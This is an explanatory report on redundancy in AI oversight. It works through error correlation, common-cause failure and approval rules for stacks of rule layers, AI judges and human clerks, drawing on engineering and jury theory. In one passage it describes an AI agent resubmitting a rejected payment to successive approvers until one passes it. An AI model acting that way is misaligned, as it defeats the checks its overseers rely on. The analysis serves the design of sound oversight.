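# Redundancy and independent checks in the oversight of AI systems

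## What is an independent check, and why use more than one?

AI systems now write software, answer customers and move money, and the organisations that run them usually want the results reviewed before they take effect. An *overseer* is a person, an AI model or an ordinary program that examines an AI system's output or action and can object to it or stop it. A *check* is one examination of one output or action by one overseer. *Redundancy* means having more than one overseer or component do a job that one could do alone. Aircraft designers, hospital pharmacists and accountants relied on redundancy long before language models existed, and much of the evidence on second checks comes from their fields.

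### One payment, three overseers

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent, a large language model (LLM) that can act through software tools, handle its incoming invoices. Companies already let AI do some of this work from start to finish with little human involvement, according to *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, a report by the market research firm Forrester. An invoice arrives for €48,000 of pump parts, and the agent proposes a bank transfer.

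Three overseers examine the proposal before the money leaves. The first is a *rule layer*, a conventional program that blocks actions matching fixed patterns or failing fixed comparisons. It compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record (a three-way match, in accounting terms). It also compares the bank account with the one on file for the supplier. Next, an *AI judge*, a second language model, reads the invoice and related correspondence and returns a verdict. Finally, a clerk sees the payment on a screen and approves or rejects it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes much the same stack as a common way to gate the actions of AI agents: rules, one or more AI judges, and sometimes a person.

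A *miss* is a bad payment that an overseer lets through, and a *false alarm* is an objection to a good one. A *joint miss* is a bad payment that all three overseers let through. The effect of these errors depends on the *approval rule*, which turns several verdicts into one decision. If any objection blocks the payment, only a joint miss loses money, but one false alarm is enough to hold up an honest supplier. If the majority decides, two misses are enough to lose the money, but a single false alarm doesn't block a good payment. Some rules give the overseers unequal weight. In the design that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends, a mechanical rejection overrides an AI judge's approval, never the reverse. Other rules require a set number of approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators of software projects can let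 an AI reviewer's approval count toward that number.

Misses alone are a poor measure of an overseer. A clerk who rejected every invoice would never miss a fraud and would soon have no suppliers. Signal detection theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people checking AI-assisted work, deals with this by scoring both errors together. Let H be the share of bad items an overseer objects to and FA the share of good items the overseer objects to. Sensitivity is then

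d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. A clerk who catches 90% of bad invoices and objects to 10% of good ones has a d′ of about 2.6. If the clerk catches the same 90% but objects to half of the good ones, d′ falls to about 1.3, and at 90% for both it is zero: the clerk's objections carry no information. This matters for redundancy because, when any objection blocks, even a second overseer who flipped a coin would halve the remaining misses. It would also block half of all good payments.

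### What the clerk needs before the check counts

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is *causal power*, which means that the clerk's rejection must actually hold the transfer. A stop button that does not work offers only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the clerk's objections by default. The second is *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation, its risks and the available remedies to see when and how to act. The third is *self-control*, the ability to decide and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Their example is a job monitoring autonomous vehicles that is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, which a bonus for paying suppliers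 quickly could weaken by giving the clerk a reason not to check carefully.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the test is whether the clerk is effective enough for this job. Their argument is conceptual, and they say it will take considerable empirical research to work out which features of a job serve which condition. But it does imply that if the payment system releases transfers whatever the clerk clicks, the clerk doesn't count as an overseer, and the company has two overseers rather than three. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a later framework that shares two authors with the Sterz paper, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

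### Ways to arrange the checks

Two overseers can work on the same case at the same time. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's science agency, CSIRO, describes a version in which identical AI components run side by side. The system accepts a result only when the components agree, and a person can review the cases where they disagree. This requires extra computing, and waiting for every component's result can add delay. Each component does the whole job, and because they are identical, they share the same flaws.

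More often the overseers work one after the other, as in the invoice case, and the later overseer sees only what the earlier one passed. By the time payments reach the clerk, bad ones are rarer, and those that remain are the ones the rule layer and the judge could not detect.

*What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020), a paper about hospital medicines, uses "check" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a comparison of information from two sources. A double check is the same comparison done twice, by one person or two. The paper uses *plausibility review* for judging something against one's own professional knowledge. Matching the account number to the supplier file is a comparison, while asking why a supplier that has banked in Lyon for twenty years now wants to be paid in Vilnius is a plausibility review. A company could pay two people to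 do the comparison without anyone doing the plausibility review, so it is worth asking which part of the examination happens twice.

A split of duties works differently, because it requires two people's consent but doesn't require anyone to repeat an examination. The employee who enters a supplier's bank details may not approve payments to that supplier, so a theft takes two dishonest people, or one dishonest and one careless. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its rulebook for federal managers, lists this segregation of duties among the basic control activities. Software teams apply it to AI agents too. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Copilot's coding agent asks a user to review its finished work, any required approval must come from another reviewer. The separation can be weaker than it appears, though. In August, GitHub (2026)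 extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent, so the same company can supply both the author and the reviewer of a change. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that chains of agents may collapse traditionally separate roles into a single process.

When thorough checking takes a lot of resources, a simpler first check can settle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones on. A bad payment that looks ordinary to the first check then never gets a second. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports on a related design, in which an AI judge supplements a set of rules and steps in only when it is confident. The rules did well on threats with a fixed signature, but their performance levelled off on threats that depend on intent. On 630 labelled agent actions, adding the judge cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-alarm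 rate at 2.1%. Yang notes that the AgentTrust team wrote the 630 cases itself and added rules when a case exposed a gap, so the system was tested on cases that had been used to improve it. If the last check is done by a person, every case passed on uses some of that person's limited attention, a constraint that Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts at the centre of the design problem.

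An outside auditor might draw fifty payments from last quarter and check whether the rule layer, the judge and the clerk did what they should have done. The audit re-examines only a sample, usually after the money has gone, so it mainly helps to fix the process. Auditors can also find that a check never took place. NASA OIG's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), an audit by the space agency's inspector general, found that NASA had not ensured that all relevant software projects were assessed for how much independent verification they needed.

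### Three things people call independence

In hospitals, a check's independence depends on what the second checker knows. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, says two people should check separately, neither knowing the other's result. This guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* contrasts this with a *primed check*, in which two people work together or one suggests what the other should find. From here on, *independent check* means only a check made without seeing the earlier checker's verdict or working.

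It can be hard to keep a second check from being influenced by the first. A second nurse can count pills before seeing the first nurse's count, but anyone comparing two documents has to read them. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that reading itself primes the checker, so procedures can limit the bias but not remove it. One of their suggestions is to read the digits from right to left. AI output can also prime people. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high computed risk score for a defendant and then leans toward the same view. One possible remedy they mention is to show the score only after the judge has formed an opinion.

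Engineers tend to use "independent" in another sense, to mean that the checker does not depend on the other party's goodwill or pay. At NASA, a separate team tests whether software meets its requirements and its users' needs, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its definition from the engineering body IEEE, under which the team must use its own expertise, belong to a separate organisation that chooses what to test and how, and have a budget that the developers do not control. The US National Academies called independence the most misunderstood characteristic of this practice. In the invoice case, a clerk who reports to the manager who ordered the pumps is not independent in this sense.

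The remaining meaning is statistical. Two overseers are independent in this sense if knowing that one has erred on a case doesn't help you predict whether the other has. *Error correlation* measures how far they are from independence, on a scale from 0, where their errors are unrelated, to 1, where they always err together.

Checkers can make the same mistake even if they cannot see each other's verdicts and are paid separately. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier writes to say that its bank has changed, and an employee updates the supplier's file. Three weeks later, the fraudster sends an invoice that copies the details of a genuine order. The rule layer passes it because it matches the order and the delivery record, and its account number matches the file. The AI judge finds the letter about the new bank, accepts it as the explanation for the new account number, and approves the invoice.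 The clerk has not seen either verdict, works in another department and gains nothing from approving quickly, but reads the same documents and approves it too.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List analyse this structure for juries. The classical theorem about majority votes treats the truth as the latest common cause of all the votes. Dietrich and List argue that in courtrooms and many expert panels, the latest common cause is instead a shared body of evidence, which can mislead everyone who reads it. Ten more clerks with the same file would not help much, but one phone call to the number in the supplier's original contract probably would. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of probabilistic independence. The right one depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

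Besides evidence, checkers can share other sources of error. Pfeiffer and colleagues list noise, confusing drug labels and common habits of thought as reasons two nurses checking separately may both miss an error. KPMG warns that if the paying agent and the AI judge run on the same model, a single flaw in it can affect both. A checker does not have to come from outside to make errors unrelated to those of the other checkers. A purchasing clerk who depends on the purchasing manager for promotion but knows the supplier's bookkeeper by name might be the only person to spot the fraud.

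### Why add checks at all?

The simple case for redundancy is that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole. The classic reference is von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), based on lectures from 1952. Von Neumann considered circuits of simple logic gates, each giving a wrong output with some probability. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises the result that a designer can drive the probability of error toward zero with enough redundancy.

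Condorcet's jury theorem gives a similar result for votes. If each voter is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, a larger group is more reliable, and a very large one is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial, and some rival theorems favour a small group. Designers of stacked checks on AI agents rely on the same reasoning when, as Yang notes, they assume that the layers' error rates multiply.

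The forged letter gives one reason for doubt. If every overseer misses the same cases, three checks cost three times as much as one and catch little more. How much errors overlap has to be measured, and it may differ between two clerks, two AI judges, and a clerk paired with a rule layer.

The other doubt is that people, unlike logic gates, may work less carefully when someone else is doing the same check. Pfeiffer and colleagues say that double checks can turn into a mindless routine in which each person relies on the other, and that a junior colleague may not dare to report a senior's error. In a design exercise that applied their framework to a hiring process, Gaube and colleagues identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two designated overseers, but they did not measure this effect. Psychologists call the drop in a person's effort when others share the task *social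 loafing*. A second check could also make people more careful, since those who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if the drop in effort is large enough, adding a second check lets more errors through. A clerk who misses 10% of bad invoices when working alone is better than two relaxed clerks who each miss 35%, because the two together would miss about 12% even if their errors were unrelated.

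## How much can a second or third check add?

If the errors of several overseers are unrelated, their miss rates multiply. Suppose one clerk misses 10% of bad invoices, and a second clerk, working separately, also misses 10%. The second clerk catches nine out of ten of the bad invoices that got past the first, so if any objection blocks a payment, the pair misses 1%. A third such clerk lowers the miss rate to 0.1%, and six together would miss one in a million.

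But each new clerk has to be as good at catching the bad invoices the others missed as at catching bad invoices in general, and there is usually no reason to expect that.

### Overlapping errors

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two overseers, and let ρ (rho) be their error correlation. Then

joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that accept the same false claim. The formula holds for any two overseers because it is the definition of correlation rearranged. If each overseer is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing this covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots in the formula) gives ρ.

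With miss rates of 10% each and ρ = 0.3, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, since the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 is also 0.3. The joint miss rate is 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% that plain multiplication gave, but still much lower than the 10% for one clerk. The second clerk now catches 63% of the first clerk's misses instead of 90%.

When both overseers have the same miss rate p, the share of one overseer's misses that the other repeats is p + ρ(1−p). For accurate overseers p is small, so this share is close to ρ. Overlap therefore matters most when the overseers are accurate. If each misses 1% of bad cases and ρ = 0.3, they jointly miss about 0.31%, which is 31 times the 0.01% expected under independence. With the same correlation but individual miss rates of 40%, they jointly miss 23% instead of 16%. Gorbett and colleagues remark that the correlation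 term is often small next to the other term. With equal miss rates and ρ = 0.3, the correlation term ρ(1−p) is smaller than p only if p is above about 23%.

The joint miss rate of two overseers can never exceed the better one's own miss rate, because the better one misses every case that both miss. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of miss rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are unrelated, the pair misses 0.5% of cases. If the weaker overseer misses everything the better one misses, it adds nothing and the pair misses 5%. That is ten times as much, even though each overseer is as accurate as before. If the two never miss the same case, the joint miss rate is zero, which is possible as long as their individual miss rates don't add up to more than 100%.

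The upper bound also means that, at worst, an extra overseer catches nothing new. This holds only if a single objection is enough to block an action and the first overseer doesn't miss more because someone else is also checking, an effect known as social loafing.

A correlation well below 1 can mean that a second check is useless. Overseers with different miss rates can't always err together, so the correlation between their errors can't reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.69, and at that value the weaker overseer catches nothing that the better one misses. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also express each correlation as a fraction of the maximum that the two miss rates allow.

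Choosing a second overseer for being different can raise the joint miss rate if that overseer also misses more problems. Suppose we start with the pair that jointly missed 3.7% and replace the second clerk with someone whose errors overlap much less with the first clerk's (ρ = 0.1) but who misses 30% of bad invoices. The joint miss rate rises to 4.4%.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Two clerks who never speak to each other can still miss the same invoices. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why the same thing can happen with computer programs. At the time, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification, running the programs side by side and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programmers who might take on the job. For each input x,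 let θ(x) be the share of those programmers whose program would fail on x.

Now pick two programs at random. On a given input x, their failures are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs that the programs will meet in use, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product of the failure rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, programs that fail independently on each input still tend to fail together across all inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins land tails together 26% of the time, compared with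 25% if they were independent.

Suppose 90% of bad invoices are fairly easy to spot, 10% are hard, and every clerk has the miss rates in the first row below.

| | Easy to spot (90% of bad invoices) | Hard to spot (10%) | All bad invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Two clerks both miss | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |
| Three clerks all miss | 0.01% | 16.6% | 1.7% |

The clerks don't confer, and their miss rates multiply among hard invoices and among easy ones. Yet two clerks together miss 3.25% of all bad invoices, which corresponds to an error correlation of exactly 0.25. This happens because the first clerk catches a larger share of the easy invoices, so more of what remains is hard. Hard invoices make up 10% of all bad invoices, 55% of those that get past one clerk, and 93% of those that get past two. The third clerk catches fewer than half of the invoices that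 are left.

Making the second check an independent one can't fix this, because it doesn't make hard invoices any easier.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a more extreme example, which they call contrived. The programs face five possible demands, and every program handles the only common one correctly. A single randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, whereas they would both fail only 0.003% of the time if their failures were independent. A second program removes only about a third of the failures, because nearly all of them come from two demands that most programs fail on.

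Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried distributions that seemed reasonable to them. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the cut would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, where five would be enough under independence. This effect comes from the variance of difficulty, so it can occur even when failure rates are low.

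The same reasoning applies to machines. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996), Littlewood describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the worst case, every such pump fails under some conditions and none fails under the others, so the second pump adds no protection.

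### Checking by a different method

The clerks in the table share a method: they read the file. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt and Lee model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

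(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose the company replaces the second clerk with someone who ignores the file and telephones the supplier, using the number in the original contract. This caller catches nearly all the forged bank letters, missing 1% of the hard cases. But the supplier's receptionist won't notice a duplicate invoice or a wrong quantity, so the caller misses 11% of the easy ones. Overall, the caller misses 10% of bad invoices, the same as a clerk. The clerk and the caller both miss 0.05 × 0.11 of the easy invoices and 0.55 × 0.01 of the hard ones, which is 0.55% in each group. Their overall miss rate is therefore 0.55%, compared with 3.25% for two clerks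 and 1% for two overseers with unrelated errors.

Littlewood and colleagues say that whether the negative case is useful in practice "remains moot", and that nobody could currently justify assuming it in a real application. They do think it reasonable to believe that what is hard for one method will always differ somewhat from what is hard for another. If only one of two programs has to work, and the methods are equally reliable on average, even a partial difference makes a pair built by different methods better than a pair built by the same method. Littlewood and Miller proved a similar result for larger groups in which one working program is enough. With three equally good methods and five programs to build, it is better to split the programs two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one.

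The condition about equal reliability matters. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who uses the best available method, A, for the first program and a very different method, B, for the second. If B produces much worse programs, the A–B pair can fail more often than two programs built with A. Two mediocre methods that differ sharply can also beat the two best methods. The manager would need to know a good deal about how each method performs on each kind of case to tell which situation applies, and Littlewood and colleagues say this knowledge is usually missing.

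### One cause that defeats everyone

Safety engineers often use a cruder model of overlap. They separate the failures that a component suffers on its own from those that come from a *common-cause failure*, one event or flaw that defeats several redundant parts at once. The *beta factor* is the common part as a share of the total:

β = λ_c / λ,

where λ is the component's overall failure rate and λ_c is its rate of failure from common causes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, trace the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and think it may be the most widely used approach across industries. They point out that it assumes a common cause always takes out every component.

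Translated to n overseers who each miss a share p of bad payments, the joint miss rate is roughly

βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ.

Suppose that each clerk's miss rate p is again 10%, and that 27% of those misses come from forged paperwork that would fool any clerk. Two clerks then jointly miss about 3.2% and three miss 2.7%. A hundred clerks also miss 2.7%, because adding clerks reduces only the misses that forgeries don't cause. To get below 2.7%, the company has to stop the forgeries or find an overseer whom they don't fool.

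Littlewood cites an earlier report on hardware, in which the data put β between 0.07 and 0.4. The report gives the example of a system that works as long as any two of its three components work, and that must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, each component could fail on 18 demands in 1,000. With realistic common causes of failure, each could fail on only about 5 in 1,000.

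Littlewood also doubts that β stays the same as components improve. Testing may remove the faults peculiar to one component and leave the shared ones, which would raise β as each component gets better. There was little hard evidence either way. If β does rise, a company that trains its clerks until each misses half as many invoices shouldn't expect the joint miss rate to halve too.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

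The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters that would carry the same information as a panel whose errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ),

where k is the number of voters and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k unrelated votes divides the variance by k, but if every pair has correlation ρ, it divides the variance only by k/(1+(k−1)ρ).

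Five voters with ρ = 0.25 count as 5/2 = 2.5 votes, and fifty count as about 3.8. As k grows with ρ fixed, the figure approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 4 here.

Plugging this number back into the multiplication rule can badly understate the chance that everyone is wrong at once. For example, five clerks who each miss 10% of bad invoices, with an average correlation of 0.25, would together miss 0.1 to the power 2.5, or about 0.3%, if they were equivalent to 2.5 independent clerks. But with a correlation of about 0.25, five clerks together miss 0.5% in the example with easy and hard invoices, and 2.7% in the example with forged paperwork.

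Any two clerks look the same in both examples. The examples differ in whether an invoice that has fooled two clerks will also fool the rest, and an average over pairs doesn't measure that. Eckhardt and Lee raised a similar objection in 1985, when they questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of identical errors varies from input to input. So anyone who wants to know how often a whole panel fails should count the cases that all its members got wrong. In Kohli's main test, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

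### When the majority decides

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes how the size of a group of independent voters affects the chance that its majority is right on a question with two possible answers. In its simplest form, every voter has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group makes the majority more likely to be right. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, rising to 84% in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding pairs makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time in a group of three and 32% in a group of five.

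Kohli says this theorem is the logic behind panels of AI judges. But a panel whose members are right more than half the time on average can still become less accurate as it grows. The clerks in the table catch 90% of bad invoices overall, but only 45% of the hard ones. The figures below assume that a majority of clerks must object to stop a payment.

| Clerks voting | Misses with easy and hard invoices | Misses if errors were independent |
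|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 101 | about 8.4% | practically 0% |

A very large group of clerks gets every easy invoice right and every hard one wrong, so its miss rate rises back toward 10%. Under majority rule, this company's miss rate is lowest with five clerks. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar example in which seven programs were optimal and adding more made the system less reliable, though still better than a single program. In another example, which they thought highly unlikely in practice, all programs work except on a small set of inputs, where 60% of them fail. Voting among any number of programs is then worse than using just one.

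Majority voting also weakens the case for mixing methods. Littlewood and colleagues report that even when three methods are equally reliable on average, a two-out-of-three vote among programs built by each can do worse than a vote among three programs built by one method. A vote among three programs built by one method can also do worse than running three copies of a single program. The proof that diversity helps applies to systems where one working program is enough.

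### Who has to say yes?

The arithmetic so far has counted only misses, but overseers also raise false alarms. Suppose two overseers each object independently to 5% of good payments, and any objection blocks a payment. Both approve a good payment 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so 9.75% of good payments are blocked. With ten such overseers, 40% would be blocked. Overlap between false alarms lowers the total, because some of the objections fall on the same payments. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two overseers' false alarms, the 9.75% falls to 8.3%.

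If a payment instead needs only one approval, the two overseers block a good payment only if both object to it, which happens 0.25% of the time when their errors are unrelated. But a bad payment gets through if either overseer misses it. If each misses 10% of bad payments, 19% get through.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares these two arrangements as ways of running an economy. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau screens every project and sends the ones it approves to a higher bureau for a second screening. In a *polyarchy*, two firms screen projects separately, and a project rejected by one can still go to the other. If each screen accepts a given project with probability a, the hierarchy accepts it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability 2a − a². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2a(1−a), so it accepts more good projects and more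 bad ones. Neither arrangement is better in general, but the case for polyarchy gets stronger as the stock of projects improves.

If two overseers each approve 95% of good payments and 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of the good payments and 18% of the bad ones. Those payments go through if one approval is enough and are blocked if both are required. Requiring both is therefore better if letting all the bad payments through would cost more than about half as much as blocking all the good ones.

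A company can create a polyarchy without meaning to. If an AI agent can resubmit a rejected payment to a different approver, one approval is enough, whatever the written policy requires. If five approvers each miss 10% of bad payments and their errors are unrelated, an agent that submits a bad payment to each in turn will get it approved 41% of the time.

Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) examines how far the loss of the space shuttle in 1986 resulted from the way NASA was organised. It expands the political scientist Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public administration into a broader theory of organisational reliability. A space agency can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by holding back a safe one. If several units must each approve a launch, an unsafe shuttle has to get past all of them, but any of them can needlessly delay a safe one. If approval from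 any one unit is enough, needless delays become less likely but unsafe launches become more likely. Advice to add redundancy is therefore not much use until someone has said which error they most want to prevent.

Between these extremes are rules that require k approvals out of n. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz give the probability that such a committee accepts a project:

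h = Σ C(n, j)·aʲ·(1−a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Putting in the miss rate for a gives the committee's miss rate. Putting in the probability that one member approves a good payment gives the share of good payments that pass, and the rest are false alarms. The next table does this for three overseers who each miss 10% of bad payments and object to 5% of good ones. The formula assumes independent errors, so the middle column adds the misses when the bad payments are the easy and hard ones from before.

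| Approval rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, easy and hard cases | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any objection blocks (3 of 3 must approve) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Majority decides (2 of 3) | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Any approval passes (1 of 3) | 27.1% | 21.9% | 0.01% |

Majority rule is the only one of the three that improves on a single overseer in both respects. Moving from majority rule to "any objection blocks" reduces misses further but holds up more good payments. The number held up for each additional bad payment stopped depends heavily on how rare bad payments are. If 1 payment in 200 is bad and errors are independent, it is about 1,000. The stricter rule may be worth using for transfers of €48,000, but surely not for train tickets.

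Adding a check or changing how the checks vote doesn't help against a common cause that fools every overseer. Rausand and Lundteigen note that in the beta-factor model the common-cause term is the same however the components vote.

Sah and Stiglitz worked out the best value of k, the number of approvals a committee should require. Majority rule is optimal if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and if an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. If bad projects weigh more heavily than good ones, and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, the best rule requires at least a majority and often more. The best k rises by less than one for each new member, and by about half when the two kinds of error are equally likely. A company that adds a fourth approver and still requires unanimity may therefore be tightening its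 rule more than it should. In this model, members report only yes or no, and their error rates do not change with the rule.

Real overseers can adjust how readily they object, so it is fairer to judge the value of a second overseer while keeping the rate of false alarms about the same. An overseer who misses 10% of bad payments and objects to 5% of good ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9. If the company adds a second overseer with the same sensitivity and lets either one block a payment, it can tell both to object less readily. When each objects to only 2.5% of good payments, each misses about 17% of bad ones. If their errors are unrelated, together they object to 4.9% of good payments, about the same as one overseer did, and miss 2.8% of bad ones, down from 10%. With a correlation of 0.3 for both kinds of error, the pair objects to 4.2% of good payments and misses 7.0% of bad ones,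 so the second overseer helps much less.

Sah and Stiglitz argue in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that enough decision makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly as long as each does better than chance, but the cost of employing so many prevents this. Adding clerks can help even with the hard invoices that most clerks approve. Each clerk objects to 45% of those but only 5% of good ones, so with a thousand clerks, a rule that stopped any payment to which at least a fifth objected would sort nearly all invoices correctly. But if a forged letter looks exactly like a genuine one, clerks who have only the letter to go on will object to both at the same rate, so no approval rule based on their votes can separate the two.

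## What have engineers learned from redundant machines and software?

A spare pump protects well against wear because bearings and seals wear out at different times, so when one pump fails, the spare will usually still start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, treats the benefit of redundancy as generally accepted for hardware but warns that a similar conclusion "is not immediate for software". Software doesn't wear out. If a program contains a mistake, so does every copy of it, and all the copies fail on the same input.

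Machines can fail together too. Two pumps of the same model have the same design flaws. If they share a power supply, both stop when it fails, and if they are in the same room, a single flood can ruin both. A technician who fits a seal backwards in one pump may well do the same in the other.

### The backup that failed first

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. The two had identical hardware and software, and the flight computer would switch to the backup if the active unit failed. Both had stopped by 30 seconds after lift-off, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the backup had stopped one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit, for the same reason.

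The software in each unit converted a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The conversion had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, so the number became too large. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung as far as they could go.

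Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off. It was left over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown.

The Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a unit has broken at random, it makes sense to shut it down and switch to the spare. But when the fault is in the design, the same rule shuts down every identical unit that receives the same data, so a third unit would have stopped too.

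### Measured shares of common failure

The best public figures on how often redundant units fail together come from nuclear power. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the US nuclear regulator, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives averages based on plant experience from 1997 to 2015. In groups of two identical units, about 2% of failure events disabled both. About 0.5% disabled all three units in groups of three, and about 0.25% disabled all four in groups of four.

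These shares can be turned into the gain from each extra unit. Let q be the chance that any given unit fails when needed, and α_k the share of failure events that take out exactly k of the m units. The chance that one event takes out all m is then

m·α_m·q / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + m·α_m).

The denominator is the average number of units lost per failure event. The next table assumes that each unit fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and that the system needs only one working unit.

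| Identical units | All fail, per million demands, using the nuclear shares | All fail, per million demands, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 41 | 1 |
| 3 | about 14 | 0.001 |
| 4 | about 10 | 0.000001 |

The second unit removes 96% of the failures that a single unit would have. The third removes two thirds of what is left, and the fourth removes less than a third of what remains after that. If failures were independent, each added unit would remove 99.9% of the remaining failures. A fourth identical pump is therefore usually not worth buying, though a second usually is.

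The share varies widely between components. It is highest in the database for the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, when extreme conditions clog them. About 15% of those events clog both screens of a pair, so if one clogs, the chance that the other clogs with it is about 27%, compared with 4% for the average component.

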